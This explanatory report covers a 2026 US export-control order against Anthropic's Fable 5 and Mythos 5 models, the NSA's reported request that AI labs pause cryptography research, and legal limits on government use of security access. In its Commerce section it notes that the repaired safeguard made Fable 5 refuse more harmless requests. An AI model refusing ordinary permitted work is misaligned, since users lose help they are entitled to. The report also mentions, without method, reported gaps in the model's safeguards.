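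The court never decided any of this. Legion dropped the suit in July after Commerce had lifted the controls, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) recounts. Shutzer, one of the Spencer Fane lawyers who represented Legion, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process. Judges can sometimes rule on a dispute that is already over if it is likely to happen again and always ends too quickly to litigate. But a small company that has its product back has little reason to pay for more litigation. Commerce could issue another such order, and a company challenging it would have no ruling from this case to rely on.

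### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's commitments grew between the second and third letters. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote on June 26 that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By June 30, according to Spencer Fane's summary, the company had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on standards for "current and future model releases".

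Anthropic published a more detailed list the same day:

1. Early access: for models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, government testers will get both the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
2. Information: Anthropic will quickly tell officials about significant ways round its safeguards, let them test its fixes, and show them its reports on hackers before it publishes them.
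3. Research: dedicated Anthropic teams will work on "shared government priorities", and the company will set aside a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
4. Standards: Anthropic will help write a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

It is hard to tell how many of these promises Commerce extracted. Anthropic had already cooperated with the government on testing for nearly two years, and it describes the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals without saying which is which. Fortune (2026) interpreted the promises as an attempt to prevent another delay. Anthropic would probably have offered some of them anyway, since it had long favored outside testing.

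The repaired safeguard was directly related to the order's stated purpose. It also made Fable 5 less useful to customers, because the model now refused more harmless requests and passed some routine coding work to an older model. Computing power for government research and early access to future models both go beyond the original problem. The research promise is also the episode's clearest effect on research direction, although Anthropic hasn't said how many people or chips are involved, and it might well have chosen a joint project on AI security anyway.

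Neither side announced an end date for the promises. The original controls had no end date either, since Lutnick wrote on June 12 that they would last "until further notice", according to News Times (2026). His June 30 letter ended the controls but reserved the right to bring back a license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane, a firm that had a client in the dispute, points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The sentence it quotes from the letter is as broad as the firm says.

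### An emergency measure or a lasting hold

The government had some good reasons to act quickly. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software weaknesses better than any other model and nearly all human experts, and Fable 5 differed from it only in its safeguards. When a company that knew Anthropic well reported a gap in those safeguards, officials couldn't spend a year writing a rule while the public kept using the model. Amodei had argued that same month that the government should be able to block a model if outside testing showed unacceptable risks. Just Security adds that without broader safety laws, Commerce may have had no option except a private order to one company. The order also didn't last long, and it ended once Anthropic had dealt with the reported problem.

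The order's design is harder to explain as an emergency measure. A ban on foreigners does not stop an American criminal who finds the same gap. Officials had no reported plans for similar controls on other labs' models with comparable abilities, and Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated, saying the order proved he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. These facts made some observers suspect that the government was punishing the company again, but the evidence for that is thin. Lutnick, not Hegseth, issued the order, and he spoke to Anthropic regularly and lifted it in less than three weeks.

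Commerce could have acted in good faith on June 12 and still gained leverage. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a public post in which Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked together "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is odd because the government had just disclaimed any licensing of models. Even on June 30, when foreigners no longer needed a license for Mythos 5, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners would get it.

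The order gave other labs reason to take notice. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers at the government's request and told officials who those customers were. It called this a short-term step. There is no sign that OpenAI received an is-informed letter, and it may have had its own safety reasons, but it made the decision while a competitor's best public model was still offline. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could get the next lab to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the June executive order. That warning makes a voluntary review much harder to refuse.

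By September, Lutnick was talking about Anthropic in terms of loyalty. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side," he said in an interview for Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). Around the same time, Brown publicly praised a post by Trump in favor of data centers. Executives flatter presidents for many reasons, and nobody has shown that Commerce asked for the praise. Anthropic also hadn't given in on everything, since it was still fighting the Pentagon in court. But a company has to care whether the secretary likes it when a letter with no stated criteria can take away its main product.

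Most likely, officials responded to a danger they believed was real, perhaps an exaggerated one, and then used the end of the order to get a continuing say over Anthropic's releases. How much this matters depends on whether the company ever wants to release something that officials oppose. There has been no public case of that since June.

Commerce could have kept an emergency power with less discretion. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which abilities worry them, they could publish a temporary export category with technical thresholds that apply to every lab. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that CAISI should lead model evaluations instead of the intelligence and cyber agencies, because a standards body's work under public agreements is more transparent than classified benchmarking. CAISI has no authority to restrict models,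 so another agency would still have to make that decision. If the export control bureau kept that power, the two roles wouldn't be fully separate, because the bureau and CAISI both answer to the commerce secretary. Kessler told the House hearing that he expected more rules on frontier models but didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

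## The NSA and cryptography research, 1977 to 2026

In late 2026 the NSA reportedly asked AI labs to stop looking for weaknesses in encryption, and three reportedly stopped. This is the most direct known case of American security officials influencing what a lab researches. The NSA had tried to restrain cryptography research once before, starting in the late 1970s, when most researchers in the field outside government were university professors. Officials had several legal tools then but ended up with a voluntary system that researchers could ignore.

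Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping information secret and proving who sent it, protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates. The NSA breaks foreign codes and also helps protect American ones. These two jobs can conflict, because a newly found weakness stays useful to the agency's codebreakers only while few people know about it, but defenders of American systems need everyone to stop using the weak method.

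### The warning letter of 1977

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all the advanced work on codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT used a related idea to devise RSA, a practical system that much of the internet still uses.

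In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published many of the new cryptography papers. He gave his home address and didn't mention the agency. He warned that publishing work on encryption or presenting it to foreigners without a license could break the arms export rules, which covered technical data about codes as well as code machines. Violators could go to prison. The NSA said Meyer had acted on his own, and a Senate committee that looked into it agreed.

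The letter had some effect anyway. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper, which thousands of *Scientific American* readers had requested, while its lawyers considered the risk. At an IEEE conference that October, Hellman presented two papers for his students, who stood beside him on the stage. They had planned to give the papers themselves, but a Stanford lawyer thought a professor could better withstand a long court case.

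In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the president's science adviser that officials couldn't constitutionally use the export rules to stop private researchers from publishing their own ideas about codes. But the rules stayed in force, so cautious researchers still had reason to worry.

### A secrecy order and a research grant

George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. The following April he received an order forbidding him to disclose the invention, with a possible penalty of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The university's chancellor protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order in June. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later described the order as an attempt to hold a line that others had already crossed. A group of inventors in Seattle got a similar order that spring for a voice scrambler,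 and officials didn't lift it until the fall.

The dispute over Adleman was about research funding. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, had been letting the NSA review proposals on cryptography. In the mid-1970s, NSA staff had told the foundation that only their agency could legally fund such work, but the foundation's lawyers found no such law. In August 1980 the foundation told Adleman that it wouldn't pay for the cryptographic part of his proposal because the NSA wanted to fund it.

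Adleman refused. He hadn't asked for the NSA's money, and he worried that it would come with restrictions on publishing. Inman called the episode a misunderstanding. After press coverage and a meeting at the White House, the foundation itself agreed to pay for the work. Adleman could turn the NSA down because another public agency could fund the same research, and because his work needed little more than salaries and time.

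### Voluntary review in the 1980s

Inman wanted an arrangement that didn't depend on surprise letters. He had talked publicly about a law that would let the government restrict some private research on codes, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons. At his request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group in 1980. Its members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 it recommended a voluntary system:

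1. The NSA would tell researchers and journals which kinds of papers it wanted to see.
2. An author could send the agency a manuscript before publication.
3. The NSA would reply promptly and explain any change it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed.
4. If they disagreed, an advisory committee of five people could give an opinion. The NSA's director would appoint two of them, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from names put forward by the National Academy of Sciences.
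5. The author and the journal could publish anyway.

Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought restraints would hold back the encryption that private citizens needed and wouldn't stop foreign researchers. Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, argued for restraints in January 1982. He warned scientists that Congress was likely to pass a more restrictive law if they didn't cooperate.

Probably a few hundred papers went through the system during the 1980s, and the NSA asked for changes to only a handful. Some authors at MIT sent their papers to the agency and to colleagues at the same time, so an objection would usually have come too late to keep a result secret. Researchers faced no penalty for staying out of the system, and more and more of the important work came from Israel, Europe and Japan.

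By 1989 the NSA could do little to stop publication, as a case at Xerox showed. The company sent the agency a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stood beside Hellman in 1977, and the NSA asked Xerox not to publish it. Xerox agreed, but a reader passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

The system gradually fell out of use. It probably did little harm, since the NSA rarely objected. It also seems to have done little to protect American codebreaking, although a few of the papers it affected may have mattered more than outsiders can know.

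### Bernstein and published code

The government still had export controls, which became more important in the 1990s as companies began putting encryption into ordinary software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged the controls in *Bernstein v. United States*. In 1992 he had asked the State Department, which consulted the NSA on such questions, whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The department answered that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license.

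Bernstein sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech protected by the First Amendment. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in San Francisco, ruled for him 2–1. The majority objected mainly that the licensing system gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision, and didn't let applicants get a judge to review a refusal.

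The victory is often overstated. The full court agreed to rehear the case, which canceled the panel's opinion as a precedent. In January 2000 the government relaxed its rules so that people could generally publish encryption source code online after notifying officials. A judge dismissed the case in 2003 after the government said it wouldn't enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. In a similar case in 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open how far the government could restrict it.

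*Bernstein* would help an AI researcher who wanted to publish a new attack on encryption. It is less useful to a lab that keeps the attack to itself, because Bernstein's complaint was that he couldn't publish.

### Secrecy orders and their cost

Davida's order came under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which is still in force. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency decides disclosure would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year in peacetime, but officials can renew it any number of times. An inventor can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation, first from the agency and then in court. About 6,000 orders were in effect in the early 2020s, many of them on inventions the government had funded.

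Agencies can disagree about what to keep secret. In 1987 the Army requested and got a secrecy order on a method of proving one's identity without revealing a password. Shamir and two colleagues had invented the method in Israel and already described it at conferences. The NSA reportedly helped get the order lifted.

The Invention Secrecy Act applies only to inventions in a patent application. A lab that found a mathematical weakness in RSA would not need to apply for a patent, and might not be able to get one. For AI research, the history of secrecy orders is therefore mainly useful as evidence of how compulsory secrecy affects later work.

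The best evidence comes from the economist Daniel Gross's *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023). It examines about 11,000 American patent applications that officials ordered kept secret during the Second World War, in fields such as radar, electronics, synthetic materials and cryptography. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended, so Gross could see which inventions they had covered and what happened next. He compared companies' patenting in fields where they had received orders with their patenting in other fields, and compared secret inventions with similar ones that stayed public.

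Companies shifted their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after the orders ended. Secrecy also made inventions harder to turn into products and reduced the number of later inventions that built on them. But it seems to have served its purpose of keeping sensitive technology out of public view.

Gross can't fully separate the effects of secrecy and peace, because officials chose inventions with military uses and demand for some of these fell in 1945. Companies may also have kept inventing in these fields without applying for patents. Still, the lasting shift suggests that even a temporary order can make a company wary of a subject. The inventors in his study had finished their inventions before the orders arrived, but a pause in research can prevent a discovery.

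### What the labs found in 2026

At first the labs published what they found. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 28, 2026) described two attacks found with its Mythos Preview model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The other improved on earlier attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

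The later findings did affect systems in use. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The private talks had been going on since the summer. The labs hadn't broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

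On November 30 Anthropic published different research, on lattices. These mathematical structures underlie some post-quantum cryptography, new encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. The attack in Anthropic's papers would itself need a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists.

Two days later the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It cited companies' disclosures about "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but didn't name the systems. Eight technology companies backed the call. On the same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the problem was, and the price of bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell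 sharply.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). According to the statement, the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always been there, but they didn't affect the government's post-quantum standards and weren't an immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had reported the problems promptly, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods.

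### The reported request to stop

The statement didn't mention the pause that The New York Times had reported two days earlier, citing people familiar with the matter. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency had asked the two companies weeks before to stop their work and limit any further research to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA.

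On December 6, Reuters cited two unnamed sources who said that Google had paused too and that the NSA had shown the companies proposals for much broader restrictions. Geo News carried the story as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

| | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| The findings | The NSA and both companies confirm that weaknesses exist | The labs might be able to break some encryption with enough computing power |
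| The request | Neither the NSA nor the labs had confirmed or denied it | The NSA asked the labs to pause |
| When work stopped | No company has announced a pause | Anthropic in October, Google in November, OpenAI "recently" |
| Disclosure | The companies consult the government on what to disclose and when | The NSA may require a first look at significant findings |
| Researchers | The companies have restricted access to the findings | Sensitive work may require a security clearance |
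| Customers | Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks | The NSA may seek limits on what commercial users can do |

The NSA probably did make the request. The Times, Reuters and Axios all reported it, although they may have shared some sources. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to confirming it on a podcast released on December 6. He said the government was right to decide how such sensitive work is done and "who sees what when", but he didn't say that the NSA had asked OpenAI to stop.

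It is less certain which labs paused and when. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every lab had paused, while Reuters' sources said all three had. Only one of those sources gave the October date for Anthropic. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, puts OpenAI's pause in November, but also dates the NSA's order to the week before the article, which doesn't fit with Anthropic stopping in October.

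Anthropic's lattice papers appeared during its reported pause. The company may have finished the research before October, or the request may have covered only attacks on systems in use. The joint statement used the present tense to describe testing models' cryptographic abilities, and it agreed with the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. A lab could say all of this while holding back from new attacks, but the statement doesn't read as though Anthropic wanted to stop.

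### How the NSA's position had changed

In 1977 professors had the knowledge to do cryptography research, and they could continue with paper, modest computers and a conference to attend. The NSA knew a great deal that they didn't. British codebreakers had secretly worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption a few years before American researchers published them, and revealed this only in 1997. To stop the research, an agency would have had to persuade dozens of professors at many universities, and most of them wanted to publish.

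In 2026 a few companies had the unreleased models, computing power and unpublished results. This made a quiet government request far more effective, because three companies could halt much of the most advanced American work. Their employees were also used to keeping research secret from competitors. But the advantage may not last long. Reuters cites estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind.

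The NSA had little to withhold from the professors. It could offer grants, which Adleman didn't need, and influence decisions about patents and export licenses. A modern lab depends on the government in many more ways. The NSA's director decides which unreleased models fall under the voluntary review scheme, and the agency has intelligence about hackers that no company can buy. It is also part of the Pentagon, which was fighting Anthropic in court when the company reportedly stopped its work. Every lab had seen the Commerce Department shut off Anthropic's newest models in June.

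No one has reported that the NSA threatened to use any of this. The labs also had their own reasons to agree. They had brought the problem to the government themselves, and any lab whose discovery helped criminals empty bank accounts would face public anger and lawsuits. So the pause doesn't prove that officials used leverage, although a lab that thought the request was a mistake would have had good reason to keep quiet.

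In the 1970s officials could cite published rules that carried criminal penalties, although the Justice Department doubted that the rules were constitutional when applied to private research. The reports of the 2026 request mention no law. According to Geo News, Reuters couldn't establish whether the new proposals would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

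The government has some possible legal tools. Export rules cover certain technology for breaking codes, and their exemption for published research wouldn't protect a secret finding that a lab shared with a foreign employee. The Commerce Department could try sending another letter like the one it sent to Anthropic in June. And if the small teams that coordinate with the NSA receive classified information or government money, officials would find it easier to classify what the teams discover next. Cooperating could therefore give officials a legal power they lacked when they made the request.

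### The arguments for a pause

The best reason for a pause is that it would keep labs from making a discovery of this kind, which would be very easy to steal. Model weights are large files that a company can try to keep on a few guarded computers, but a mathematical method might fit on a few pages or in one researcher's memory. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could take the labs' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption, and adds that the labs are responsible for their own security.

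Replacing weak encryption also takes a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI knew exactly what was wrong before almost anyone else, yet they don't expect to finish converting their own systems until the first half of 2027, though the critical ones will be done sooner. Their earlier plans had allowed several years. Hospitals, banks and local governments will probably be slower.

Some equipment can't be fixed with a software update because devices often check that new software is genuine using a method built into the hardware. The NSA warns that agencies that buy the wrong equipment now may have to replace it later. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) reports that national security systems face a January 1 deadline in this transition.

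The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they can. Switching to new encryption won't protect a message that a foreign agency copied in 2024. That message will stay secret only if nobody finds, steals or publishes a practical way to break the old encryption until its contents no longer matter. This risk is a reason to keep methods of attack secret for years, but it is a reason to halt research only if American labs are likely to be the source of the attack.

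### The arguments against it

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts much of the case for secrecy. She welcomes closer coordination between the labs, security agencies and researchers, and considers careful disclosure essential when engineers need time to fix a system (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she opposes slowing the discoveries themselves. People trust a cipher because experts have spent years failing to break it, and she doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. She has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is standard among cryptographers.

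Research on attacks also helps defenders decide what to replace first and how long to make their keys. This work matters especially now because many organizations are about to move to newer systems. Anthropic, for example, found HAWK's weakness before anyone had to rely on it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote in July that there could be no better time for AI to get good at this work. If the pause also covers attacks on post-quantum systems, organizations could rush to adopt a method with a flaw that a paused project would have found.

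Checking the results also takes people. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green explains that anyone can verify an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the secret key. A subtler result, such as the faster attack on AES, is much harder to check. Even when a computer can verify the proof, an expert often has to confirm that the theorem describes the real cipher. A small team working with the NSA would have fewer such experts, and might raise a false alarm or miss a real attack.

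The pause may also reduce American labs' lead. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and estimates put Chinese labs 90 days behind. The loss probably matters less than those figures suggest, because the estimates refer to AI models in general, which Anthropic has kept developing. But a Chinese lab with a slightly weaker model and no pause could still reach the same result first. American officials would then have less warning and might not know that anyone had found it.

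Both sides are partly right, because they are often arguing about different things. The risk of theft and the slow replacement of vulnerable systems are good reasons to limit who sees a working attack and to delay publishing it. They are weaker reasons to stop looking for flaws, especially in the systems meant to replace the old ones. A temporary halt could still make sense while a lab improves its security, if officials said which work it covered and what the lab had to do to resume, but no such terms are public.

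### Clearances and a first look

The reported proposals would go well beyond a pause. A first look could give the NSA a few days to warn the operators of vulnerable systems, but it could also give the agency time to use a weakness against foreign targets while Americans remained exposed to it. According to Wheatley, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that with the NSA, "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". The government has a process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws it knows about, but it isn't clear whether findings from AI labs would go through it. Setting a fixed deadline for passing on warnings, or giving the first look to an agency that doesn't break codes, would reduce this risk.

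Governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Because foreigners can't hold full clearances, the labs would have to seek exemptions for their many foreign experts or give the work to Americans. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research if the government classified it.

The requirement would be easier to defend if it covered only people who handle a working attack on a system in use, rather than everyone who uses an AI model to study codes. A broad version would also be hard to enforce against the people it excluded. Soghoian expects foreign companies to continue research that Americans can't do, and a cryptographer excluded from a project in San Francisco could do similar work for one of them.

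## Legal limits on how security access may be used

A lab that wants security help usually has to show officials where its security is weak, and sometimes what its unreleased models can do. In 2026 the labs also told the NSA about flaws in widely used encryption, which the agency could exploit as well as help fix. Laws and agreements in other industries already limit what officials can do with this kind of access. They would only partly protect a lab, because each covers only one kind of abuse.

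### Use limits and the infrastructure information program

A use limit bars officials who get information or access for security from using it for anything else. The main American example is the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program, which grew out of a 2002 law and serves companies that run systems such as power grids and pipelines. A presidential commission had found these companies reluctant to share confidential business information with the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security*.

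A company sends its report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), states that it is volunteering the information and expects protection, and certifies that the information isn't normally public. Protection starts when the report arrives. Under the rules in eCFR's *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information*, officials then face these limits:

- Public release: they can't disclose the report under freedom of information laws.
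- Lawsuits: neither an agency nor anyone else can use it directly in a civil case without the company's written consent.
- Regulation: agencies can't use it for "any other collateral regulatory purposes" unless the company and the program's manager both agree in writing.
- Leaks: an official who knowingly discloses it without authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose the job.

These protections apply even if the company sends the information to get a grant or another federal benefit. That would matter to a lab, which would often report a weakness to get help.

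It isn't clear how much of a lab's information would qualify. The program covers information about systems so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would seriously harm the country. A lab whose model helped run hospitals could probably get protection for a report about an outage. Stolen weights are a harder case, since the thief copies the model and leaves the original running. But the program's manager can declare whole categories of information protected in advance and let employees of other agencies receive it. CISA could probably use these powers, without a new law, to cover some of what labs now tell the NSA or CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center.

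The limits have large gaps. Under U.S. Code (2024), an agency can freely use the facts in a lab's report if it also gets them another way. So a regulator could use its own powers to demand the lab's records. The rules also forbid indirect regulatory use of the report, but the lab would have trouble showing that the report had prompted the demand. Officials can also use a report in a criminal investigation, including one by a foreign government. Since willfully breaking export rules is a crime, a lab that reported a foreign employee's access to controlled files might be giving prosecutors evidence against itself.

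Enforcement is also weak. The U.S. Code gives companies no right to sue under the program. Its criminal penalty covers disclosure but not misuse, so an official who kept a report secret while using it to bargain with the lab would risk much less than one who leaked it. The program's manager could, however, deny that official access to future reports. The program also doesn't stop an official who keeps every report confidential from attaching unrelated conditions to further help.

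The legal promise of confidentiality didn't persuade every company to share information. In 2006 GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security define what information agencies needed and explain how they would use it. Four years later, GAO found that some companies still didn't want to share proprietary information with the government, partly because they feared public disclosure and a loss of market share. The 2010 review looked at cybersecurity partnerships in general, so it doesn't show that this program had failed.

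### Keeping the helper apart from the regulator

A lab might trust an agency more if the agency couldn't punish it. Britain has tried this with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organizations that hackers have attacked. A separate body, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), can fine those organizations for failing to protect personal data. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, companies had hesitated to call the NCSC because they thought it would tell the ICO.

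In September 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) signed a memorandum. The NCSC promised not to give the ICO information from an organization it was helping unless the organization consented, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *ICO Encourages Organizations to Cooperate with NCSC*. The ICO agreed to look for ways to show that working with the NCSC would reduce fines, The Record reported. Reducing fines rewards companies for getting the NCSC's help, but it also makes that help a little harder to decline.

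The memorandum isn't legally binding, so a future government could drop it without asking Parliament. It also doesn't stop the ICO from sharing information with the NCSC. Edgar writes in *NCSC and ICO Sign Agreement to Partner on Cyber Threat Intelligence* that the ICO gives the NCSC details of particular incidents when they have national significance.

The pending Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make the separation less important. Companies in regulated sectors would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and the NCSC would learn of them at the same time as the regulator (Cyber Exchange's *What are the key areas of focus*). The data regulator could also exchange information with other public bodies, such as the tax authority, subject to safeguards (UK government factsheet). The King's Speech of May 13, 2026 confirmed that Parliament would carry the bill over to its next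 session, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026).

The NCSC is also part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. The memorandum separates the NCSC's help from fines but not from spying, so it wouldn't reassure a lab that feared an intelligence agency might exploit a flaw before anyone fixed it.

American aviation has a stronger separation between collecting safety reports and punishing pilots. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake weeks earlier, but the warning hadn't reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a program for reporting such mistakes, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over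 collecting the reports.

Pilots can send NASA reports of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call a pilot with questions, and they remove the pilot's name and other identifying details before sharing the report. FAA rules forbid the FAA to use these reports for enforcement, except when they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of an accidental violation from another source, it will usually waive the penalty for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. NASA has received around two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

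Keeping pilots' safety reports to NASA separate from the FAA works partly because there are so many pilots. There are only a handful of frontier AI labs, so people in the field could probably guess which one had reported a break-in at a cluster of a certain size. An agency like NASA could still keep a lab's report from regulators, but it couldn't easily hide who had sent it. Its independence would also depend on who funded it. The FAA funds most of NASA's program and could weaken it by cutting that funding, even without access to the reports.

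### What Ralls won and lost

A company can't correct a mistake in the government's reasoning if it doesn't know the reasoning. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four planned wind farms in Oregon, near airspace the Navy used for training. It hadn't told CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments. President Obama ordered the company to sell the wind farms, and it sued.

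In July 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the president had taken Ralls's property without due process. Wakeman (2014), in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS*, notes that no federal court had previously considered how due process applied to the committee's work. Squire Patton Boggs' *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) lists what the government owed the company:

1. notice of the action it planned to take;
2. access to the evidence it had relied on, as long as the evidence was unclassified;
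3. a chance to rebut that evidence.

Ralls had already met with CFIUS and given it information. The court said this wasn't enough because Ralls never had the chance to address the government's concerns. A company that knows the government's concerns can sometimes offer a smaller remedy, such as moving a turbine instead of selling the whole project.

Ralls still couldn't see the classified evidence or get a court to decide whether the wind farms were dangerous. The appeals court sent Ralls's remaining claims back to the trial judge, according to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014). The government then produced unclassified documents, as vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* reports, and the two sides settled in 2015 without a trial on the president's reasons.

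The ruling also depended on Ralls already owning the wind farms. JD Supra points out that most companies notify CFIUS before they complete a deal, so they may not yet have any property to defend. A cautious company that notifies CFIUS first can therefore have a weaker claim than one that buys first.

*Ralls* would help a lab more if officials took away something it already had, such as a data center or a signed contract, than if an agency stopped inviting it to threat briefings. Under *Egan*, nobody has a right to a clearance, and a lab would have even more trouble claiming a right to intelligence. Courts also let officials act first in an emergency if the company gets a prompt chance to respond afterward. This rule helped the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit's Anthropic ruling.

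### When a request becomes a threat

Officials can ask companies for almost anything and press their case, but the First Amendment forbids them to use threats to suppress speech, even when they threaten a middleman instead of the speaker. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered unfit for young people. The commission couldn't ban a book or fine anyone, but it mentioned in its letters that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited the distributor to ask what he had done about the lists. He stopped selling the listed books.

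Four publishers sued and won, although the commission had never contacted them. Similarly, an AI lab's customers or researchers might be able to challenge pressure on the lab, even if the lab preferred to stay quiet.

The Court applied the rule to a financial regulator in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, met privately with executives of the insurance market Lloyd's after a school shooting. She allegedly told them she would be less interested in their unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, would be unconstitutional coercion. They considered her power over the insurers, what she had said, and how the insurers had reacted. Even if the insurers had broken the law, an official can't offer them leniency in exchange for help in punishing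 someone's views.

The conduct alleged in NRA v. Vullo comes close to the case that worries labs most, in which an official with power over export licenses or contracts offers to overlook one problem in exchange for something else. But the Supreme Court assumed that the NRA's account was true, as judges do at that stage of a case. In July 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo had immunity from the claim for damages because earlier cases hadn't clearly established that her alleged conduct was illegal. An official who pressures a lab in a new way might escape personal liability for the same reason.

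### Conditions on government help

In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that the government can decide what its money pays for but can't use the money to control what a group says outside the funded program. Congress had required groups that received American money for fighting HIV abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, which some groups feared would drive away the people they were trying to help.

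Under this rule, an agency could make a lab keep a classified briefing secret and limit who reads it. It probably couldn't make the lab endorse the administration's AI policy before getting the briefing. A ban on releasing a model would be harder to judge, because the law on AI output as speech is unsettled.

The Court admitted that its line was hard to draw, since the government can define a program broadly enough to include almost any condition. An agency that described its program as "protecting American security" could claim that the program covered a lab's public criticism of the military. That claim would fail if the program were described as "protecting model weights from theft", so a lab negotiating a security partnership has good reason to insist on a narrow statement of purpose. Its foreign subsidiaries may have less protection, because the Court ruled in a 2020 follow-up case that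 the groups' foreign affiliates had no First Amendment rights.

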